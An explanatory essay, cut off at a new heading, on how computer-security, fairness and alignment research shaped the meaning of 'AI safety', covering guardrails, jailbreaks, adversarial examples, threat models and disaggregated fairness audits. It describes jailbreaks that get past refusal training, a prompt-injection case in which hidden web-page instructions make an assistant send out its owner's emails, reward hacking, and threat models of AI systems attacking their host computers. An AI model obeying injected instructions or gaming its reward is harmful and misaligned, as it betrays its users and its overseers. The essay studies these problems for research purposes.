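# How computer security culture and machine-learning fairness culture shaped the meaning of AI safety

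## The research communities and how they met in language-model safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial-intelligence systems from doing harm, but researchers disagree about its scope. Some reserve the phrase for the risk that a very capable system escapes human control. Others apply it to any harm that a system in use does to the people around it, and some include attacks on the system itself. Much of the disagreement is between three research communities. People in the security tradition, who trained in computer security, study attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. People in the fairness tradition study how automated systems treat different groups of people and who is accountable for the results. The alignment community, which was the first of the three to call its work "AI safety", studies systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, including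 cases that end in catastrophe. Since chatbots reached a mass public at the end of 2022, all three have been studying large language models.

### How a language model learns to refuse

Developers first train a large language model (LLM) to predict each next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of documents. After each prediction, they adjust the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The resulting model can write fluently about most subjects in the collection, including burglary and racial insults. Nothing in this first stage trains it to decline a request. Developers can also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that its text triggers actions.

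Language models learn to refuse requests in later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations, some of which pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Many companies also add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's request or the model's reply and can block it. "Guardrail" is a common word for all of these measures.

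Fine-tuning makes some answers unlikely without reliably removing the knowledge behind them, so an unusual phrasing can still bring them out. Users call a prompt written for that purpose a jailbreak. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that guardrails reduce accidental harm but that determined attackers get around them easily. Researchers differ over which of these facts is the important one, depending a good deal on the field they trained in.

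### Venues and what they teach

"Culture" here means a community's habits: what it accepts as evidence, how it publishes, and what it rewards. Computer scientists pass on these habits mainly through conferences. Volunteers from the field review each submitted paper and reject most of them, and hiring committees judge candidates by their accepted papers. The submission rules also set standards that every author must meet. Doctoral students learn what counts as a good result largely by seeing which papers reviewers accept.

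Reviewers can also teach people what to leave out. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a 2024 journal issue on AI and power, described this to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. They had gathered papers that had trouble getting published and asked the contributors for their earlier reviews. Metcalf said many of those reviews in effect advised against naming power, or complained that the paper was too negative about the community. These are the editors' recollections of papers they liked, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

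Security has the oldest venues of the three communities. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has met since 1980, and *The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, in Retrospect* describes how it grew from a community gathering into the field's premier research meeting. Its peer conferences are USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). These conferences cover secure systems in general, and machine learning was a late addition, one topic among many. *IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy Celebrates 40th Anniversary* (IEEE Computer Society, 2019) reported 84 accepted papers that year, a third more than the year before, and announced a new prize for papers ten to twelve years old that have had a lasting impact on the field.

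Security researchers publish ways to break systems, so their venues have ethics rules. In its call for the 2027 conference, USENIX tells reviewers to judge the ethics of every submission, both in how the authors did the research and in what may follow from it. The chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

The fairness tradition got its own conferences in February 2018. One, called FAT*, grew out of FAT/ML, a workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that had been running for more than four years. The conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT, after the 2020 meeting. According to a press release on ACM FAccT's site, the organisers expected over 450 people at the 2018 meeting at New York University's law school, with 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials. The two keynote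 speakers were a law professor and a professor of government who directed a data-privacy laboratory.

The two papers that won awards there show the range of the work. One measured mathematically how much accuracy a classifier loses when its designers constrain it to be fair. The other examined a risk-prediction tool that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to screen hotline calls, and combined statistical tests with a study of the setting. Researchers call the second kind of work sociotechnical, because it treats a system as the model together with the people, institutions and uses around it. ACM FAccT has since moved further in that direction, and its *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* page now includes in the conference's scope the question of whether anyone should hand a decision to a computing system at all. Security researchers rarely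 have reason to ask that question, because they usually start from a system that somebody has already decided to run.

The other new conference, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which ACM SIGAI announced in *New Conference* (2017), included a broader range of participants from the start. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists a session on value alignment on the first morning and a session on bias and fairness an hour later, in the same room and with the same chair. The opening public panel discussed the consequences of superhuman intelligence. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, both of which exist largely because of concerns about catastrophe. The alignment and fairness communities were therefore taking part in the same conference years before ChatGPT, so their contact did not begin in 2023.

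### The community that had the name first

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the alignment community to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much smarter than people could end human history if its goals were even slightly wrong. Most machine-learning researchers had no obvious way to work on this philosophical worry until *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave them one. Its six authors, who worked at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, said that extreme scenarios about superintelligence were unnecessary and tended to produce imprecise speculation.

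Amodei and colleagues organised their work around accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, but builds and deploys a system that produces harmful results nobody expected. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for finishing quickly will knock over a vase in its way (a negative side effect), and one that earns reward for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera (reward hacking). The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check often whether the robot is meeting it. A robot that should bin sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones cannot ask the office staff about every object (scalable oversight). Finally, the learning process may do damage even when the objective is right.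 A robot experimenting with mopping techniques should never put a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

None of these examples involves an attacker or a group of people who fare worse than another. Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems, gives each a one-line question and a few citations, and calls research on them urgent. The security question is what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system, and the fairness question is how to keep such systems from discriminating. The paper therefore places accidents inside AI safety and treats these other problems as related but separate. One of its examples is hard to classify this way. Under distributional shift, it mentions a language model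 that produces offensive text while rating that text, with high confidence, as fine. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues could treat this as a statistical error on unfamiliar data. Once the public had chatbots, many people would treat it as a harm to whoever the text offended.

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later re-examined the same text from the fairness side and objected to the boundary. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they matched each of three problem definitions to a real-world case and looked for the parts of each case that the original scheme did not cover.

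The alignment community also lacked the usual institutions of an academic field. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reports that it then had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at large machine-learning meetings, and a few specialised laboratories. Its research often included forecasting when AI would reach various abilities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalistic article in Transformer, describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem, avoiding academia's drawbacks but perhaps giving up some of its strengths.

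The fullest study of that ecosystem is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in *First Monday* in 2024. According to a summary by Princeton's CITP for an early talk, they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community. Their shared ideas come from effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of existential risk. Ahmed and colleagues looked at four places where the community works: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, these sites reinforce one another. Each recruits people and produces claims about AI, which members then carry into companies, universities and policy organisations.

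*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for a code of research conduct, draws on the *First Monday* study's account of a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and may drift into a single way of thinking. It proposes requiring members to document their claims so that outsiders can check them. Peer review serves roughly this purpose in security and fairness venues, although some reviewers are insiders themselves.

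Ahmed both studies and criticizes the community. She told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into these causes and a tight-knit group looked likely to gain influence. She also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's links to effective altruism. The study describes the culture from the perspective of a somewhat suspicious outsider, but the four sites are still real, and anyone can inspect much of what happens on public forums.

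It also describes a group, and members of a group differ. Ahmed kept meeting people in effective-altruist merchandise who said they liked the community but did not accept all of its ideas. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with people in the field, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them how they thought AI would go, without deferring to anyone else's view, and found more dissent from the standard views than expected. Security and fairness researchers differ among themselves too, so the habits their conferences reward are a poor guide to what any one researcher believes.

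### How the three met

An early case shows why the security and fairness communities were bound to meet. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users coaxed it into posting racist messages. Qi and colleagues cite Tay as a grey area between accident and attack, because many people who provoke a chatbot are only curious or amusing themselves. A fairness researcher would add that the messages insulted particular groups, whatever the users intended.

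For some years after that, contact was occasional. Organisers of a 2021 ICLR workshop on security and safety in machine learning remarked that the two subjects had different communities and asked them to collaborate. In May 2022 the security researcher Nicolas Papernot announced a conference, SaTML, meant to help build "a unified, coherent scientific community" around trustworthy machine learning (Papernot, 2022, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The conference's call, published by IEEE, listed new attacks and defences alongside fairness, accountability and transparency. Funders were slower to mix the subjects. Qi and colleagues point out that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had a separate programme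 for that research.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, ten weeks before SaTML first met. By then companies were using human feedback, a method with roots in alignment research, to train their models not to produce dangerous instructions or the kinds of abuse and bias that fairness researchers had been documenting. During 2023 several groups of security researchers published jailbreaks that got past this training, some written by hand and some found by automated search. Others showed that the filters had weaknesses too. Qi and colleagues present the episode as the security community's answer to alignment work. By the end of that year the British and American governments had announced institutes with "AI safety" in their names, and officials had to decide what the phrase covered.

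Individual researchers worked across these communities before institutions did. Peter Henderson was first author of a paper on ethical problems in dialogue systems at the first AIES in 2018, and is a senior author, with security researchers, of the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues. Such researchers are a minority, since Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship still stays within either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller's own account of security is incomplete. They describe AI security as a related field that adapts the alignment community's concerns to present-day systems, but Amodei and colleagues were already citing a separate literature on attacks against machine learning in 2016. USENIX now lists research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, under "Security of ML".

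## Threat models in computer security: planning for an attacker

Security researchers judge a system against a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A claim that a system is secure means little without one, since a door that keeps out a passer-by may not keep out a locksmith. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, breaks the threat model into parts that a tester can fill in.

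An attacker may want to get something past the system while it otherwise works normally (a breach of integrity), make it useless to its legitimate users (availability), or extract private information (privacy). The attacker may know the training data, the features the model measures in each input, the learning algorithm, and the numbers that training produced. Some attackers can tamper with the training data (poisoning), while others can only alter the inputs to a finished system (evasion). The attacker's purpose also limits which changes are useful. A malware author can rewrite a program to get it past a detector, but the rewritten program still has to do its damage.

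Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy has everything except the key. Designs leak, and replacing one is far more trouble than changing a key. In machine learning the assumption also makes for a severe test, because the damage done by an attacker with full knowledge (a "white-box" attack) is an estimate of the most that any less informed attacker could do. Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it learned from animal pictures. The attacker can train a substitute on similar pictures and develop an attack against it, which will often work on the original too.

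Planning for an attacker requires different tools from planning for accidents. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and the receiver computes it again. If noise has changed the text, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But someone who changes the text on purpose can attach a new checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that nobody can compute without a secret key.

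### Average loss and worst-case loss

The same difference appears in the mathematics of machine learning. Developers ordinarily train and test a model on its average loss:

E[L(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, such as an email, and y is the correct answer, such as "spam". The model is f, so f(x) is the answer it gives. L is the loss, a number for how bad that answer is when the truth is y. In the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E means the average over the inputs that the developers expect the system to meet. With this simple loss, the whole expression is just the error rate. (Fairness researchers alter it in another way, by averaging separately for each group of people.)

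Security researchers put an attacker inside the average:

E[max over allowed changes d of L(f(x+d), y)]

The attacker adds a change d to the input, and "max" means the attacker chooses the most harmful change allowed. The threat model defines "allowed" as everything this attacker could do to x while leaving y the correct answer. The defender looks for the model that makes this maximum as small as possible, which makes the problem a game between the two. Because the formula averages over starting inputs, it guarantees nothing about any single input, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

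Suppose ordinary use triggers a fault in a chatbot once in a million times. At 50 million uses a day, that makes 50 accidents a day, and the developers might sensibly work on more common faults first. But someone who knows the trigger can make the chatbot fail every time. Qi and colleagues use this contrast, between one in a million and 100%, to explain why security researchers distrust probabilities estimated from past failures. If the fault instead has ten equally common triggers and the developers remove nine, accidents fall from 50 a day to 5, but an attacker who knows the tenth still succeeds every time.

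### From spam filters to adversarial examples

Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when researchers began to analyse how spammers beat filters. A simple filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and added words typical of honest mail. The researchers showed that a few such changes could fool the filter while leaving the message readable. In 2005 spammers moved their text into images. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in pictures, and spammers then obscured the text with noise, much as websites distorted letters to keep spam programs out.

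In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues asked more generally whether machine learning could be secure, and sorted attacks by whether they took place during training or afterwards. Workshops followed, and by 2013 the subject had its own literature. That year Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only one in 4,000 files. They suspected that the detector was hard to evade because it combined features in a complicated, nonlinear way.

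Šrndić and Laskov were wrong, because their attack suited simpler, linear detectors. Biggio, Roli and others soon attacked nonlinear models using the gradient, a calculation of which small changes to an input will change the model's output most. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all, so the 0.025% had reflected the weakness of their earlier attack.

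Christian Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a similar method while trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network mislabel it. They expected the object or its background to look different, but the changes were almost imperceptible. Inputs altered this way became known as adversarial examples, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures published within two years. Many newcomers to the field treated the search for the smallest change as a security test, which Biggio and Roli call the main misconception about such attacks. A small change is useful for studying how sensitive a network is, but an attacker wants the system to be as confidently wrong as possible and will make any change the situation permits.

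### How published defences failed

Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for most models of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and report how often the model withstands it, so a weak attack makes a defence look strong. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs knowing how the defence works. Kerckhoffs's advice also supports this kind of test, since a defence that fails once attackers know how it works relies on secrecy.

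By mid-2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three re-testing papers had shown that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the later total at over 50, all published at leading machine-learning venues. Researchers chose which defences to re-test, so these figures do not give a failure rate for the whole literature. Some of the original papers contained a warning sign. They reported that a defence held up better against an attacker with more knowledge than against one with less. Such a result means that the stronger attack was badly run, because the better-informed attacker can always copy the other.

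One well-known defence, which trains a network on worst-case examples, held up on images of handwritten digits when attackers could change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Other researchers defeated it with changes that were small by a different measure. Gilmer and colleagues then allowed any change to the background that left the digit readable, and the defended network got every image wrong.

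Language models make this harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that neither half of the worst-case formula applies well to them. Researchers could limit d to a small change in an image's pixel values, but a chatbot can be given any text. The loss is also hard to specify, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Automated search works poorly on text, so the strongest attacks often come from skilled people, and a defender cannot generate them on demand for training.

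Testing has also become less rigorous. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises many researchers for testing defences on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, which only measures average loss on past attacks. The paper used human and automated adaptive attackers to break 12 well-known defences, fully or substantially. It was an exception to the trend that *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* had predicted earlier that year, in which such outside re-tests would become rare because large models are expensive to run and attacks on them are inefficient.

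The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models directly. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers say they found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system they examined. Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed to find such a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. For misuse of biology, the time rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Rando and colleagues say that developers have made progress on average cases and barely any on the worst case. That is true if the question is whether an attack exists, but AISI's figures suggest that for some models and subjects, an attack now takes much longer to find.

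### The guardrail as something to defend

Developers built guardrails largely with average loss in mind, training models to refuse a fixed set of dangerous requests, and they described this work as safety. Qi and colleagues found that Meta's technical report on Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. When security researchers started publishing jailbreaks, some critics questioned why they mattered, arguing that a jailbroken chatbot might explain how to build a bomb, but its instructions were naive and impractical.

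Qi and colleagues answer that a broken guardrail matters even when the bomb would not work. Laid out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. Safety work aims to prevent harm that a system does to the world outside it, while security work protects particular properties of the system from people who want to break them.
2. Integrity is one of those properties. A system has it when it performs its intended function and nobody has manipulated it without authority.
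3. Refusing certain requests is part of what developers intend a language model to do, and it is a critical part.
4. A jailbreak manipulates the model into answering those requests.
5. A jailbreak is therefore a security failure, whatever harm the answer does or does not cause.

They also give a practical reason for studying guardrails this way. As models become more powerful, broken guardrails will probably lead to more harm, and researchers who treat attack and defence as a self-contained game now will be better prepared.

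The reasoning is familiar in security, where a cipher counts as broken once someone can read messages without the key, even if the messages are dull. A critic of the bomb example would still reject the word "critical", arguing that a refusal is worth defending only for the harm it prevents, and that refusing to give useless instructions prevents very little. Qi and colleagues can reply only by pointing to future models, so their argument depends largely on the claim that today's practice will be useful later.

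The history of image research gives that claim mixed support. Ian Goodfellow and co-authors proposed studying small pixel changes as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to other problems. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, concluded that the best solutions seem not to generalise to other kinds of attacker. The practice of adaptive testing, however, did carry over to language models, where it has already exposed weak defences.

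The game is also probably not self-contained, because someone has to decide when a guardrail has failed. Researchers often give this job to another language model, and Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. A user can also get a chatbot to produce forbidden text by asking it to repeat a harmful passage the user typed in, but this reveals no new weakness. To rule out such cases, someone has to consider what the answer would let a person do, and therefore whether it could cause harm.

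Prompt injection is an easier case for Qi and colleagues. If hidden instructions in a web page make an assistant send out its owner's private emails, the owner is a victim, and a tester can check whether the emails were sent. As developers connect more models to tools, more attacks will look like this one, and the bomb example will matter less.

### Whether the attackers are realistic

Gilmer and colleagues had already questioned this style of research before anyone applied it to chatbots. In most of the defence papers they read, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would face such a limit. The most common example in the papers was a stop sign with subtle alterations that a self-driving car would misread. But someone who wants a crash can knock the sign over or cover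 it with a bag, without knowing any machine learning, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream boxing matches do try to fool automatic copyright detectors, but they crop the picture obviously because their viewers do not mind.

The paper also describes an attacker who submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many published defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors, arguing that the number of errors matters less to security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. He also thinks it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present or never present, and would choose a defence by estimating how often one is present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice, despite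 its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Several employees of technology companies, including Meta, co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which describes how Facebook stops spam. Facebook's system checks for automated scripts, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for abnormal activity. It judges the content only after these checks, with the sort of neural network that researchers often attack. A spammer has to get past every layer and usually cannot tell which one blocked the spam.

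They also obtained a month's records from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Out of hundreds of thousands of pages, the detector marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers went through about half of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. They found blurred and cropped logos and altered company names, which phishers have used for decades, but no pages that appeared to have been made with gradient-based methods.

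This is good evidence that simple tricks work. It is weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else, because a gradient attack aims to make the detector confidently wrong, and a page that succeeded might never reach the uncertain pile. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure how any given page was made. When they presented the paper at the first SaTML conference in February 2023, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" on their last slide about the title's claim (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2023).

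They argue more broadly that attackers choose the cheapest method that works and defenders have limited money, so a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers may still be worth having. Researchers tend to measure an attack's cost by how many times it queries the system, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two needed 320 queries but took 42 days, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, needed 608 queries and took 12 days. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

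Later work has mostly narrowed the disagreement. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 people who use AI in industry, found that all six of the most-studied kinds of attack apply to real systems, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that outsiders rarely have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same complaint about research on network intrusion detectors, and says there is still no concrete evidence of a real gradient-based attack on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests a reply: an attacker without gradients could look for the same weaknesses by trial and error, so gradients mainly help testers find them faster. The PDF detector is another reason for caution, because its inventors thought it nearly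 unbeatable after testing it with an attack that was not designed for it.

Part of the objection does not apply to chatbots. Jailbreakers are not limited to changing a few letters, and ordinary users have been coaxing chatbots into misbehaving since Tay. Full knowledge of the model is also a realistic assumption when a developer publishes its weights (the numbers that training produced), since anyone can then download and retrain it. It is still true that an attacker may have easier options, such as finding dangerous instructions somewhere else. In the image research, the harm was clear, such as a crashed car, but the attacker seemed unrealistic. Jailbreakers certainly exist, so the dispute is now over how much harm they can do with the answers.

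Security researchers have also begun to write threat models in which the attacker is the AI system. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranks threat modelling for AI systems that attack the computers they run on fifth among cost-effective priorities. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or monitoring, and the paper discloses this interest. Such threat models restate an old concern of the alignment community in terms of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

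## Harm in fairness research: asking who is affected

Much of the harm that fairness researchers study occurs without an attacker. A lender's software can turn down too many applicants from one group even when everyone involved means well and the program runs as its designers planned. Fairness researchers therefore start by asking whom a system affects, then compare its effects on different groups.

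### Three kinds of harm

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks to see how computing researchers describe harm. They found strong agreement on three kinds of harm: allocative, representational and quality-of-service.

A system causes allocative harm when it distributes jobs, loans or other goods unfairly. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon tried to train a program to rank job applicants by their CVs. The program marked down CVs that mentioned women, as in "women's chess club". Engineers removed that penalty, but the program still favoured men because it had learned from the company's hiring history. Amazon dropped the project.

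Representational harm means stereotyping, misrepresenting or demeaning a group, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan as a result. In one set of tests, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" to "money" in 5%.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works less well for some people. Speech-recognition systems, for example, make more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that if a court uses such a system for its transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record and may affect the verdict, so these speakers also have unequal access to justice.

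Shelby and colleagues found agreement partly because their search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm". Their own list adds harm between people, such as online stalking, and harm to society at large.

### Gender Shades

The best-known study of unequal service, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), appeared at the first FAT* conference. It tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person in a photograph as male or female.

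Buolamwini and Gebru first checked whether existing collections of test photographs could reveal a problem. In one US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A product could have misjudged all of those women and still scored above 95%. The researchers therefore built a new benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They avoided racial categories, which differ between countries and each cover many skin tones.

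The products made these errors:

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company could have used the error rate for everyone combined to argue that its product was ready for sale, even though darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but at least 61% of each product's errors. Researchers call the practice of reporting a separate error rate for each group "disaggregated evaluation."

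The European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and skin tones varied most. The gap remained, with Microsoft's product misjudging 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. The comparison includes fewer than 30 lighter-skinned women, so it doesn't measure the gap precisely, but it is evidence against the photograph explanation. The study could not establish the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the products' training data may have lacked certain face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that correlate with darker skin in the benchmark, but the companies did not say what data they had used.

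The study has other limits. Buolamwini and Gebru accepted the products' two gender labels and judged people's gender from names, titles and appearance. They also expected more errors on everyday photographs than on the study's posed portraits, which are easy to classify. A follow-up audit examined the same companies.

### Two ways to replace an average

Developers usually minimise average loss, E[L(f(x), y)]. A disaggregated evaluation calculates the average separately for each group, and a cautious developer then looks at the worst result:

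max over groups g of E[L(f(x), y) given g]

"Given g" means the average covers only the people in group g. For Microsoft's product, the ordinary average is 6.3% and this maximum is 20.8%.

Security researchers also replace the average with a maximum:

E[max over allowed changes d of L(f(x+d), y)]

Both formulas use a maximum to keep a good average from hiding a bad case, but they apply it at different stages. In the security formula, an attacker makes the most damaging change to each input, and the results are then averaged. The fairness formula leaves the inputs unchanged, averages the results within each group, and then takes the average for the group that fares worst.

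Suppose a clinic tests two chatbots on 1,000 questions about medicines, 900 in standard English and 100 in a regional dialect. The clinic will accept at most 5% wrong answers on any test.

- Chatbot A gets 9 of the standard questions and 1 of the dialect questions wrong, which is 1% for each group. But anyone who can slip a certain string of characters into a question makes it answer wrongly every time. Its worst-group loss is 1% and its loss under attack is 100%, so it passes the fairness test and fails the security test.
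- Chatbot B gets 9 of the standard questions and 31 of the dialect questions wrong. No text that the attacker is allowed to add turns a right answer into a wrong one. Its loss under attack is therefore the same as its average loss, 4%, while its worst-group loss is 31%. It passes the security test and fails the fairness test.

The clinic would accept both if it judged them by average loss alone. It could also combine the two tests by calculating the loss under attack separately for each group.

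The worst case a tester finds depends on which attacks or groups the tester thought to include. A short list of groups can make a system look fair, much as a weak attack can make a defence look strong. Buolamwini and Gebru found a worst error rate of 20.8% for Microsoft's system when they grouped people by both gender and skin type. Grouping by gender alone would have given 10.7%, and by skin type alone 12.9%. Splitting a group can never lower the worst error rate, because at least one part must have an error rate as high as the whole group's. But as groups get smaller, their measured error rates eventually reflect mostly chance.

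Someone also has to decide which groups matter. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that audits of language models generally start with categories that US law protects, such as race and gender, and can miss those that matter elsewhere. Caste in India is one example. Attackers have a strong incentive to look for weaknesses that security testers missed, but people whose group is left out of an audit may never learn that the system works worse for them.

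### Why a fair model may not make a fair system

Group error rates still describe only the model. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts and employers, not of a tool alone. Their main example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A judge sees the estimate before deciding on release, bail or detention. They describe five "traps" that designers can fall into when they ignore the social setting in which a tool is used.

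The framing trap is to model only part of the system. A designer might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit if the court follows the software's risk categories. But judges often depart from those categories, and if they do so more often for defendants of one race, the disparities may exceed the limit.

The portability trap is reusing a solution where its assumptions no longer hold. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, but what fairness requires can differ even between two courts, and it differs far more between a court and a hiring department.

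Designers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. When software screens CVs, wrongly rejecting someone ends that person's chances, while wrongly accepting someone leads to an unnecessary interview. When software scores defendants, wrongly labelling someone as high-risk can keep that person in jail. Designers cannot determine from the formula which mistake to equalise between groups, and some fairness measures conflict with each other. Whether a decision is legal also depends on the reason for it as well as the result. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, even if firing the same person for another reason would be legal.

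The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people change their behaviour around a new tool. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. In sentencing, a score for the risk of reoffending may lead judges to focus more on keeping dangerous people locked up and less on rehabilitation, for which they have no score.

Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that some technology must be the answer. Building nothing may be the best choice if people disagree deeply about what is fair, or if nobody can measure what matters.

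Selbst and colleagues argue mostly from examples and do not measure how often each trap leads to harm. Still, their basic claim is hard to dispute, since the same score has different effects depending on what a judge does with it. They recommend that engineers include at least one social element, such as how judges respond to scores, and state which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. Security researchers have made a similar complaint about their own field. Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's layers of spam protection partly to show that fooling one classifier is different from beating the whole system.

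### From "Stochastic Parrots" to a taxonomy of risks

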